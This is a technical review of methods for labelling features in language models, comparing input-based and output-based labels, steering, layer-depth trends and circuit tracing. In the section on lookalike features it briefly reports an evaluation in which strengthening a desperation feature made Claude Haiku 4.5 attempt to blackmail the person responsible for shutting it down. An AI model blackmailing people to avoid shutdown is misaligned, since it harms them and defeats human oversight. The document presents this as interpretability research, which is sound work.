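Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small step along $d$. The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the response is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high for the topic of a document, which changes slowly, and low for the type of the current word, which changes quickly. A rule in the prompt such as "today is opposite day" can change what a direction does, and the lens gives little weight to directions that such rules affect strongly.

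An averaged lens is therefore better at showing what a state generally disposes the model to say than what that state is doing on one prompt. Test results are consistent with this. The J-lens was better than the logit lens at finding known intermediate concepts, even when averaged over only 10 prompts, but worse at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. It can also show only single-token words. On one transcript about blackmail, its top entries included "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word.

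### Testing both kinds of description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top-activating examples with labels from vocabulary projection and token change. They used 12,160 features and neurons from four models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They also combined the methods, either by giving the explainer all the raw evidence or by joining the finished descriptions.

In the input test, a language model read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same for two random features. A language model judge was given the description and had to pick which of the three sets of text matched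 it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Labels from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, and the output methods did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods did best on both tests in almost every setting. The one exception was on the input test, where the best results came from a set of neuron labels that another group had selected from several candidates by simulation score. On the Gemma 2 model, the combination gained 6% to 10% over the best single method.

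The combination probably did best mainly because the two sides supply different information. The input test may also favour it because a sentence can pass with a single activating token, and a longer description gives the writer more chances to include one. The researchers suggest this is why pooling the raw evidence did particularly well on that test.

They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the "trade war" example. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation.

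Output descriptions can also help to find inputs. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that no text in the corpus activated them, so there were no passages to label them from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and built 1,600 prompts for each from the words that the output methods returned. Of the features from the residual stream, 62% responded to at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9.1% of those from the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, and with so many attempts, some features might have been activated by chance. Still, the result shows that features often appear dead because the corpus lacks inputs that would activate them.

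### Input features, output features and steering

Input labels would be a good way to choose features for steering if they described effects well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tests choosing features by output instead. For each feature, it takes the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20.

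For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature strengthened minus $P$ without it. Across 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2, few had high values on both scores.

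One feature with an input score of 0.82 was active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess".

An input score of 0 means that the words on which a feature is active differ from the words it promotes. The feature can still have an input label. The hair feature, for example, might be active wherever someone is describing a person's appearance, and "descriptions of appearance" would then be a good input label. The input label of the "primary" feature also helps to explain the feature's effect, since the model continues as though the word had appeared in its input.

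The steering results need a similar qualification. On the steering benchmark AxBench, Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1 and reported a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results, which came from a different sample of instructions. In their own runs, filtering raised the average score by a factor of 1.9 at one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 at another (from 0.387 to 0.470). Liu and colleagues did not see these gains when they tried the filter on a smaller Gemma model, but they also used a different judge and set the steering strength differently.

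Other evidence supports the same conclusion about input labels, though not about the filter. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search dictionaries for features that matched a given concept. Several agents found features that separated relevant from irrelevant texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

### How often the two meanings differ

The agent that Liu and colleagues built writes three descriptions of each feature: the texts that activate it, the words it promotes, and how the two are connected. Their input score, described earlier, rewards a label for covering the right texts and excluding near misses. The input score of Arad and colleagues instead compares the activating words with the promoted words.

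To get the output score, the agent strengthens the feature in texts where it is already active and records the tokens whose logits rise most, $T^+$, and fall most, $T^-$. A judge marks each token as matching the output description ($a_v = 1$) or not ($a_v = 0$). The score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta(v) - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

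Suppose strengthening the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" covers the same increase but also matches "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. Without the subtraction, an agent could raise its score by writing vaguer descriptions.

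The functional score is a judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. Two of the researchers independently rated a sample of 40 features without knowing the judge's ratings. One agreed with the judge on whether the description passed in 95% of cases, and the other in 92.5%.

The team ran the agent on 250 features of a small Gemma 2 model. Both the input and the output description passed for 215 of them, and the team sorted these by how the meanings of the two descriptions were related.

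| Relation | Share of the 215 features | Example: active on | Example: makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported connection | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| Break: no supported connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of the reliably described features. Many of these shifts are small, because the sorting rules did not count a shared topic as equivalence, so 70.7% is not the rate at which input labels mislead readers. A reader could probably guess that a feature active on text about eligibility for programmes promotes "apply" and "file". It is harder to guess that a feature active on "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

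The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain, since the two raters assigned the same category to only 70% of the 40 features in their sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a higher share of similar pairs, but they used different categories and looked only at descriptions that had passed their tests. Still, in both studies the two descriptions matched for fewer than half of the features, and most of the rest had some connection a person could explain.

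### Following the effect through the next layers

Two features can respond to similar inputs and promote similar words but still do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active on the prompt. Both had top examples about the colour green, promoted words for green, and were in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

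The two features differed in the later features they connected to. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connected to features for writing colours as the hexadecimal codes programmers use. Suppressing the second feature did have an effect when the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, changing the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

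To see whether such connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank of the right feature |
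|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the examples alone, the ranking was hardly better than chance. The researchers deliberately chose groups of features that looked alike, so the figures don't apply to typical features, and ten groups is a small sample. But an auditor may also have to tell similar-looking features apart. In one test, an AI assistant is about to be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt the blackmail when strengthened. It was connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

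### What an output label can miss

Output-grounded labels also have gaps, partly because a feature's effect can depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They found few features whose removal changed the logits in a consistent direction.

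Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some common structure, while features for operations mostly did not. In one task, the model reads a random string of words, sees part of it again, and has to repeat the word that came next the first time. A feature that supports this copying promotes a different word each time, so averaging over contexts would hide its effect. A fixed list of promoted words cannot describe this feature well, but "copies the word that followed last time" may.

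Some features act mainly through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change what a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it, without matching a recognisable word on either side.

A feature's effect can also change with the strength of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At moderate positive steering, it began to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering a feature in a Gemma model produced a cleaner switch,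 from disclaimers to speaking as "we". They found no other coherent switch among the 50 features most typical of Qwen's introspective answers. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change Qwen's style had mostly begun to degrade its text too.

The same study shows why seeing no change after suppressing a feature is weak evidence that the feature does nothing: related features may compensate for its loss. The model could still write recipes after researchers suppressed any one of three related features, but when they suppressed all three, it wrote sentences with placeholders where the ingredients should have been.

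### Incomplete labels and false ones

Parkhamchuk and Payne audited 50 feature labels and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven of the 19 described the input to a feature that, in their view, was about what the model would say next. Of the other 12, seven were too broad or too narrow, two were false and three were hard to read. All 50 features came from one layer of one small model, so the proportions could be quite different in other layers or models.

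Parkhamchuk and Payne call these seven labels wrong, but whether they are depends on what a label is meant to describe. One of the features makes words related to applications more likely. A human expert labelled it as anticipating such words, and that label had a detection score of 55%. Delphi's label, which described only the input, scored 85.5%. It is the better guide to where the feature is active, but the expert's label better describes what the feature does. Parkhamchuk and Payne's own agent could have found this effect by steering, but it rarely tried, because steering earned no credit in the scores it was working towards.

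Input labels are defensible because most features in these studies have an accurate one. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the final input descriptions were accurate for 94.1% of the prompts that should activate the feature and 92.6% of the near misses that should not. The agent wrote most of those prompts, and they were short, so this is an easier test than predicting activations across a real corpus. But it covered all 250 features, including those whose output meaning differed from their input meaning. "Tourism" is a true description of the texts that activate the tourism feature, whatever the feature promotes, and is false only if read as a complete account of the feature's function.

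The first premise therefore holds in a limited form for ordinary models. A reader can learn from an input label when a feature is active, but has to guess what the feature does. The guess will often be close, because most of the words a feature promotes have some connection to the text that activates it. Better labellers and longer snippets will improve knowledge of when a feature is active much more than knowledge of what it does, since two features with the same activations can have different effects.

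The same gap occurs with tourism and cats, so it is not yet evidence that reasoning in particular makes input labels fail. But adding an output label could help with some reasoning states more than others. If the feature that is active on the wrong product 398 is part of a plan to write "Wait", an output label could include that word even if the input label is only "incorrect results". A feature that retrieves an unwritten result would be harder to label from its output, because it might promote 408 in one problem and 52 in the next.

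## How labels change with layer depth

Either kind of label may work better for features from some layers than from others. A model's first layers process mainly the words in the text, and its last layers produce the prediction of the next word. Much of the computation connecting the two happens in the middle layers. If input labels got steadily worse with depth, that would lend some support to the second premise of the case for breakdown, that many states about reasoning cannot be recognised from anything in the text.

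### An early decline in neuron scores

Atkinson and Feucht report that the simulation scores for OpenAI's 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL were generally low and fell in deeper layers. The average score of 0.147 for single neurons comes from layer 10 of 48, so most labels were already poor a fifth of the way through the model. Larger models had much lower scores than smaller ones, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht also describe work on BERT by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, who labelled directions from an early kind of sparse dictionary instead of neurons and also found that scores got worse in later layers.

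The decline in scores in GPT-2 XL doesn't show that the deeper neurons had no usable label. Scores may have fallen because deeper neurons respond to more unrelated things, or because GPT-4 missed patterns that span more text. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be counting sentences. Predictions of the same activation at every full stop would then score badly, even though a reader could count the sentences.

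### Matching features to tokens

The depth trend can also be measured without an explainer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses only the weights of the model and its SAE. Every token enters the model as a fixed vector, called its embedding. If $W_E$ is the matrix with one embedding per row, and $e_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$, then

$$r_i = W_E\,e_i$$

gives each token a score for how strongly its embedding pushes the feature to activate. For the output side, the paper uses vocabulary projection, which scores how directly the feature promotes each token.

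Each feature thus has a list of top tokens for its input side and another for its output side. A feature passes on one side if that list meets three conditions:

- The top ten tokens have similar spellings. The similarity of two tokens is 1 minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Cold" and "colder" score 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, while "cold" and "ice" score 0.
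- The same ten tokens have similar embeddings.
- A few of the top 100 tokens have much higher scores than the rest, which the researchers measure by entropy.

One Gemma feature that passed on the output side promotes "freezer", "ice" and "coldest". The researchers set the cut-off for each condition at the median among features in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model for the output side and near the start for the input side. They apply the same cut-offs to every other layer, so the pass rates are more useful for comparing layers than as absolute figures.

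In Llama-3.1-8B, a very large share of features passed on the input side in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share started near zero and climbed to over 50% at the last layer. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of features passed on either side. In the two Gemma 2 models, pass rates on both sides were high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma features passed on each side.

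The output lists correspond to real effects. The researchers removed up to 100 passing features per layer, one at a time, each on the text that activated it most. This changed the score of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a failing feature of similar size at the same position changed that token's score by at most about 0.13. The failing features also had little effect on the rest of the next-token prediction. They may matter more for later positions, which this test did not cover.

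The evidence for the input side is weaker because removing a feature cannot show what activates it. The input side's entropy condition is also very lenient. The entropy of 100 equally likely tokens is $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$, and the cut-offs were 4.598 for Llama and almost exactly 4.605 for Gemma, so a feature can pass even if its scores are spread almost evenly. Because the input scores are not normalised, their entropy also depends on the length of the encoder row. A layer with shorter rows would have a lower pass rate even if its features matched the same tokens.

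A language model judge's classifications, based on each feature's top five tokens, mostly matched the sorting. But the judge classified only features that met all three conditions or none, and for Llama's input side it covered only layers 1 to 10. Its results are therefore not evidence for the large drop after the first third, though the drop may well be real.

### Why Gemma's curves are U-shaped

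*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* attributes the difference between the models to tied embeddings. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn vectors into token scores at the end, so $W_E = W_U$. Gemma 2 ties its embeddings, while Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices.

When both token lists come from the same matrix, they differ only because the encoder row $e_i$ and the decoder column $d_i$ differ, apart from normalisation. In Gemma's SAEs these two vectors are closely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, though only about 0.55 in the early layers. An early feature that recognises "freezer" will therefore often seem to promote "freezer" as well, and a late feature that promotes "freezer" will seem to recognise it. In Llama's SAEs the vectors are much less similar and the matrices also differ, so the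 tokens a feature seems to recognise differ more from those it seems to promote.

The rise on the input side of the U-shape in Gemma's last layers doesn't show that input labels improve there, because by that depth the residual stream at a token may have little left of the token's original embedding. A feature that matches the embedding of "freezer" therefore need not be active on the word. Output labels have a similar problem in the early layers. Liu and colleagues found that in the shallow layers of Gemma-2-2B, vocabulary projection often returned tokens like those that activated the feature. An explainer given those tokens could repeat the input label and present it as an output label.

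Tying the embeddings explains the pattern well, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The Gemma and Llama models differ in many other ways, and different groups trained their SAEs. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without tied embeddings.

All three models have a stretch of layers with few recognisable token lists. Features there may have functions that such lists can't describe, such as steering attention. In an attention layer, each position has a query vector and a key vector, and it attends most to positions whose keys best match its query. The researchers called a feature a query specialist if, in a simulation from the weights, it directed over 95% of its attention to ten other features in at least one part of the next attention layer. On average, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B met this condition, compared with 10% in Llama, whose SAE has twice as many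 features. Removing a specialist typically changed the next layer's attention about 100 times as much as removing a comparable feature. Specialists occur at every depth, but the overall match between features and attention was strongest in the middle layers.

### Labels that use context

A list of tokens is the simplest kind of input label, but a feature that no single token activates can still have a clear label that mentions context. Liu and colleagues describe such a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Their agent tested nearly every token in the vocabulary, 255,994 of them, straight after the start-of-text marker, and none activated the feature. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 did, and the strongest were favourable words such as "soundness" and "flawless". The final input label correctly predicted the result for every test prompt, including the near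 misses. In a set of 100 features from five layers, the agent went back for extra scans on only five, all from layer 18.

The same study has the most direct evidence on whether input labels get worse with depth. For 50 features from each of five layers, it scores the agent's first labels and then the labels after up to ten rounds of revision. In the table, coverage is the share of prompts expected to activate the feature that actually do, and rejection is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. The output and functional scores are the ones introduced earlier.

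| Layer | Coverage, first → final | Rejection, first → final | Output score, first → final | Functional score, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.23 → 0.68 | 2.9 → 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 2.7 → 3.9 |
| 12 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.66 | 2.9 → 3.9 |
| 18 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.6 → 3.9 |
| 24 | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 3.7 → 4.3 |

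The first labels got worse with depth, mainly because they became too broad. Coverage fell only slightly, from 0.92 at layer 0 to 0.86 at layer 24, while rejection fell from 0.94 to 0.74. Revision removed most of this difference, raising rejection at layer 24 to 0.94, almost the same as at layer 0. In most of these cases, a short, usable description existed, but the first label didn't capture it.

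Output scores show a similar pattern. They were highest at layer 24 before revision, as one might expect so close to the output, but varied little between layers afterward. The functional score stayed highest at layer 24, perhaps because a feature's effect is easier to connect to the text when few layers remain to change it.

The final figures may make the labels look better than they are, because most of the test prompts were short ones that the agent wrote. The label for a feature that tracks several pages of argument could pass on such prompts and still fail on a real document.

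Other results suggest that the middle layers are the hardest to label. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write feature labels, tested five depths of Gemma-2-9B. All three of its scores were highest at 30% of depth and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered and was above 80% at both 70% and 90% of depth, while the output score kept falling. But the agent's first output scores were highest near the end of Gemma-2-2B, so the direction of the output trend may depend on the model and the test.

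Liu and colleagues also ran their agent on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 20 features from each of five layers. Without skills learned on Gemma, input scores were 0.82 at the first layer, about 0.66 to 0.70 at the middle three, and 0.85 at the last. Coverage was lowest, at 0.54, a quarter of the way through the model. The samples are small, but the scores seem to dip in the middle layers rather than decline steadily with depth.

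Some labelling systems have an assumed depth trend built in. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their parts. Its labelling prompt includes the depth of a feature's layer and a note that shallow layers tend to hold input features, middle layers abstract ones and deep layers output features. For abstract features, the prompt includes an instruction to combine the activating text with the promoted tokens, because neither is usually enough alone. This guidance may well produce better labels, but those labels aren't independent evidence that features follow the trend.

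### Three ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three ranges. The early layers mostly reflect the input. A middle band, from about 38% to 92% of depth, holds more abstract content that persists from one token to the next. The final layers prepare the next token. These boundaries come from applying the J-lens at 25 evenly spaced layers. The J-lens reads an activation as the words it makes the model more likely to say.

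| Measurement | Early layers | Middle band | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's predicted next token | near zero | slowly rising | steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis of the J-lens scores | near zero | high | falling |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | near chance | high | falling towards chance |
| Share of dimensions needed to describe the J-lens directions | small | much larger | larger still |

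Excess kurtosis measures how far a few scores stand out from the rest. For scores $s$ with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar{s})^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

A bell curve has a value of 0. If one token in 1,000 had a high score and the other 999 shared the same low score, the value would be about 995. A value near zero in the early layers therefore means that no tokens clearly stood out in the lens output.

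Persistence is the most relevant of these measurements to labelling. If the same word stays at the top of the lens from token to token, the activation probably holds something other than the current token or the next one. An explainer that looks for a pattern in the marked tokens of a short snippet could easily miss this, though one that sees more of the text might recognise it, since the topic of a document also persists.

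All four measurements depend on the J-lens, which may simply fail to read what the early layers contain. The researchers therefore looked for the first boundary in another way. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names, using the embedding $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$. Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two countries, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If $h_\alpha$ is the activation at that position in a given layer, its place on the line between the two pure cases is

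$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}$$

The value $s$ is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A. In the early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold, as if the model had selected one of the two countries. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and calculating $s$ doesn't involve the lens.

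This is good evidence that something changes at about 38% of depth, but the researchers note that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundary look sharper than it is, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. The boundary is close in relative depth to layer 11 of Llama, about a third of the way through that model, where almost no features passed the token tests. The two results may not be connected, because the studies measured different things in different models, and Gemma's U-shape has no comparable switch from input tokens to output tokens.

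### Depth and reasoning

Even a clear decline with depth would be weak evidence about reasoning. Every transformer has middle layers, whatever text it is processing, and the change at 38% of depth appeared in sentences about everyday subjects such as a sister's travel plans. Training a model to write long chains of thought doesn't add layers. Depth would support the case for breakdown only if the middle layers held more unrecognisable states when a model works through its own reasoning than when it processes other text.

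None of these studies makes that comparison. GPT-2 XL, the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and Qwen3-1.7B-Base are not reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can reason at length, but the researchers averaged its J-lens over prompts that resembled pretraining data, not reasoning traces. States about reasoning also don't have to be deep in the network. For example, the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, which check whether the numbers in a solution match, are in the lower and middle layers.

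The middle band can hold reasoning that the model doesn't write out. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At a point partway through "crookedly", the top words of the J-lens included "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively later layers. In the final layers, the lens switched to "edly", the rest of the word that the model was copying.

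A labeller that saw only the copied sentence would be given nothing that pointed to nine. One that also saw the instruction could infer that nine and seven were likely to come up, but could not easily predict at which token or layer. A feature for nine might also be active wherever the number appears in ordinary text, in which case "the number nine" would be a natural label. A detection test would count the activation on "crookedly" as an error, even though the label correctly names the result the model is representing.

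## Circuit tracing: unwritten steps and plans

"The number nine" may be an accurate label for a feature that is active partway through "crookedly", but it doesn't explain why that feature is active in a sentence about a painting. To find out, researchers have to trace what activated the feature and what it went on to affect. Circuit tracing does this within a single forward pass. It finds results and plans that the model uses without writing them, and researchers can then ask whether a reader could have recognised them from the text. This allows them to test the second premise of the case for breakdown in individual examples.

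### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder uses its features to predict what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it, so they can stand in for that layer's computation. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths there are

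$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature can write to its own layer and to every later one, so the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over all the layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Substituting these predictions for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy ones that the original predicted with high confidence. To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one) and the scaling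 factors in normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output on that prompt is then identical to the original's.

With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

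where $h_t$ is the target's total input before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature (strength 4, weight 0.5), 1.5 from features for naming a capital, and −0.3 from error terms. Its total input is 3.2, and "Texas" supplies about 63% of it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

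The graph's nodes have the same kinds of label that the other methods use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, name features by examining texts on which they are active. A name such as "say Austin" marks an output feature, which promotes a particular token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, label features by hand, using their top-activating examples and the words they promote and suppress most directly. The graph adds edges, which are hypotheses about how the model used each feature on this prompt. To test them, researchers change the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

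### The step between Dallas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with a transcoder of 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

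Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the model must have been using Texas as an intermediate step that it didn't write out.

The input label, "Texas", is accurate here. A reader who knows some American geography can tell that a phrase about the state containing Dallas concerns Texas, and a scorer given the label and the prompt would probably accept the match. The label leaves out that the model used Texas to look up a capital. Labels for ordinary features, such as those for tourism and cats, have the same gap, so this example gives little support to the claim that unwritten steps are unrecognisable.

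One prompt doesn't establish how often models work this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supplies a success rate, using the J-lens to change intermediates instead of transcoder features. *Verbalizable Representations* does this by swapping two words inside an activation $h$. If the J-lens directions for the words are the columns of a matrix $V$, then

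$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ holds the activation's two coordinates along these directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it.

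On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap could also work without any intermediate step if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

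They also found the intermediates without the lens. For each one, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split the resulting direction, which they call a probe, in two. One part lies in the J-space, meaning that it is a sparse sum of J-lens word directions. The other part is the remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping each part between two intermediates gave these results:

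| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens word directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part made up about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance but produced most of the effect. The rest worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. So for these questions, the part of the state that determines the answer can mostly be read as words, even when the model writes none of them.

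The reading part of this result has some outside support. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, using one prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" appeared at layer 25.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A plan depends more on the model's later output than an intermediate fact does, because the question in some sense implies the fact. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, rather than only at the end of that line where the rhyme was needed. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated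 them.

These features influenced the last word and also some of the words that led up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to lead up to "habit" instead. Suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a "rabbit" or a "green" feature, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

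The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead.

The J-lens found a similar plan in Sonnet 4.5. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme also influenced the wording that led up to it.

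### The same feature for a word and a plan

The "green" feature that worked as a plan in these experiments is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. An explainer given its top-activating examples would label it "the word green". That label describes the feature's content but omits its role at the line break, where "green" has not yet appeared in the poem and the feature determines how the next line will end.

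Hanna and Ameisen found the same in Qwen-3, a family of open models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first produce "a" or "an". In the model with 14 billion weights, features for accountants were active at that point and promoted "an". But these features "appear to simply represent the planned word, and not specifically in planning contexts".

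A "rabbit" feature can record what the model has just read on one token and set a target on another. Its role depends on where it is active and which later features it affects, so researchers needed its position, its edges in the graph and an intervention to call it a plan. A single label for the feature, whether based on inputs or outputs, has to cover all its uses. For example, "makes 'rabbit' more likely" is true in both cases.

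One could still try to include planning in an input label. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the line break after a couplet's first line if that line ends in such a word, but not on the break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. The researchers saw this pattern across a sample of 100 couplets. The label "words that rhyme with 'night', and a line break where the next line should rhyme with one" is short enough, and a reader could apply it without the model.

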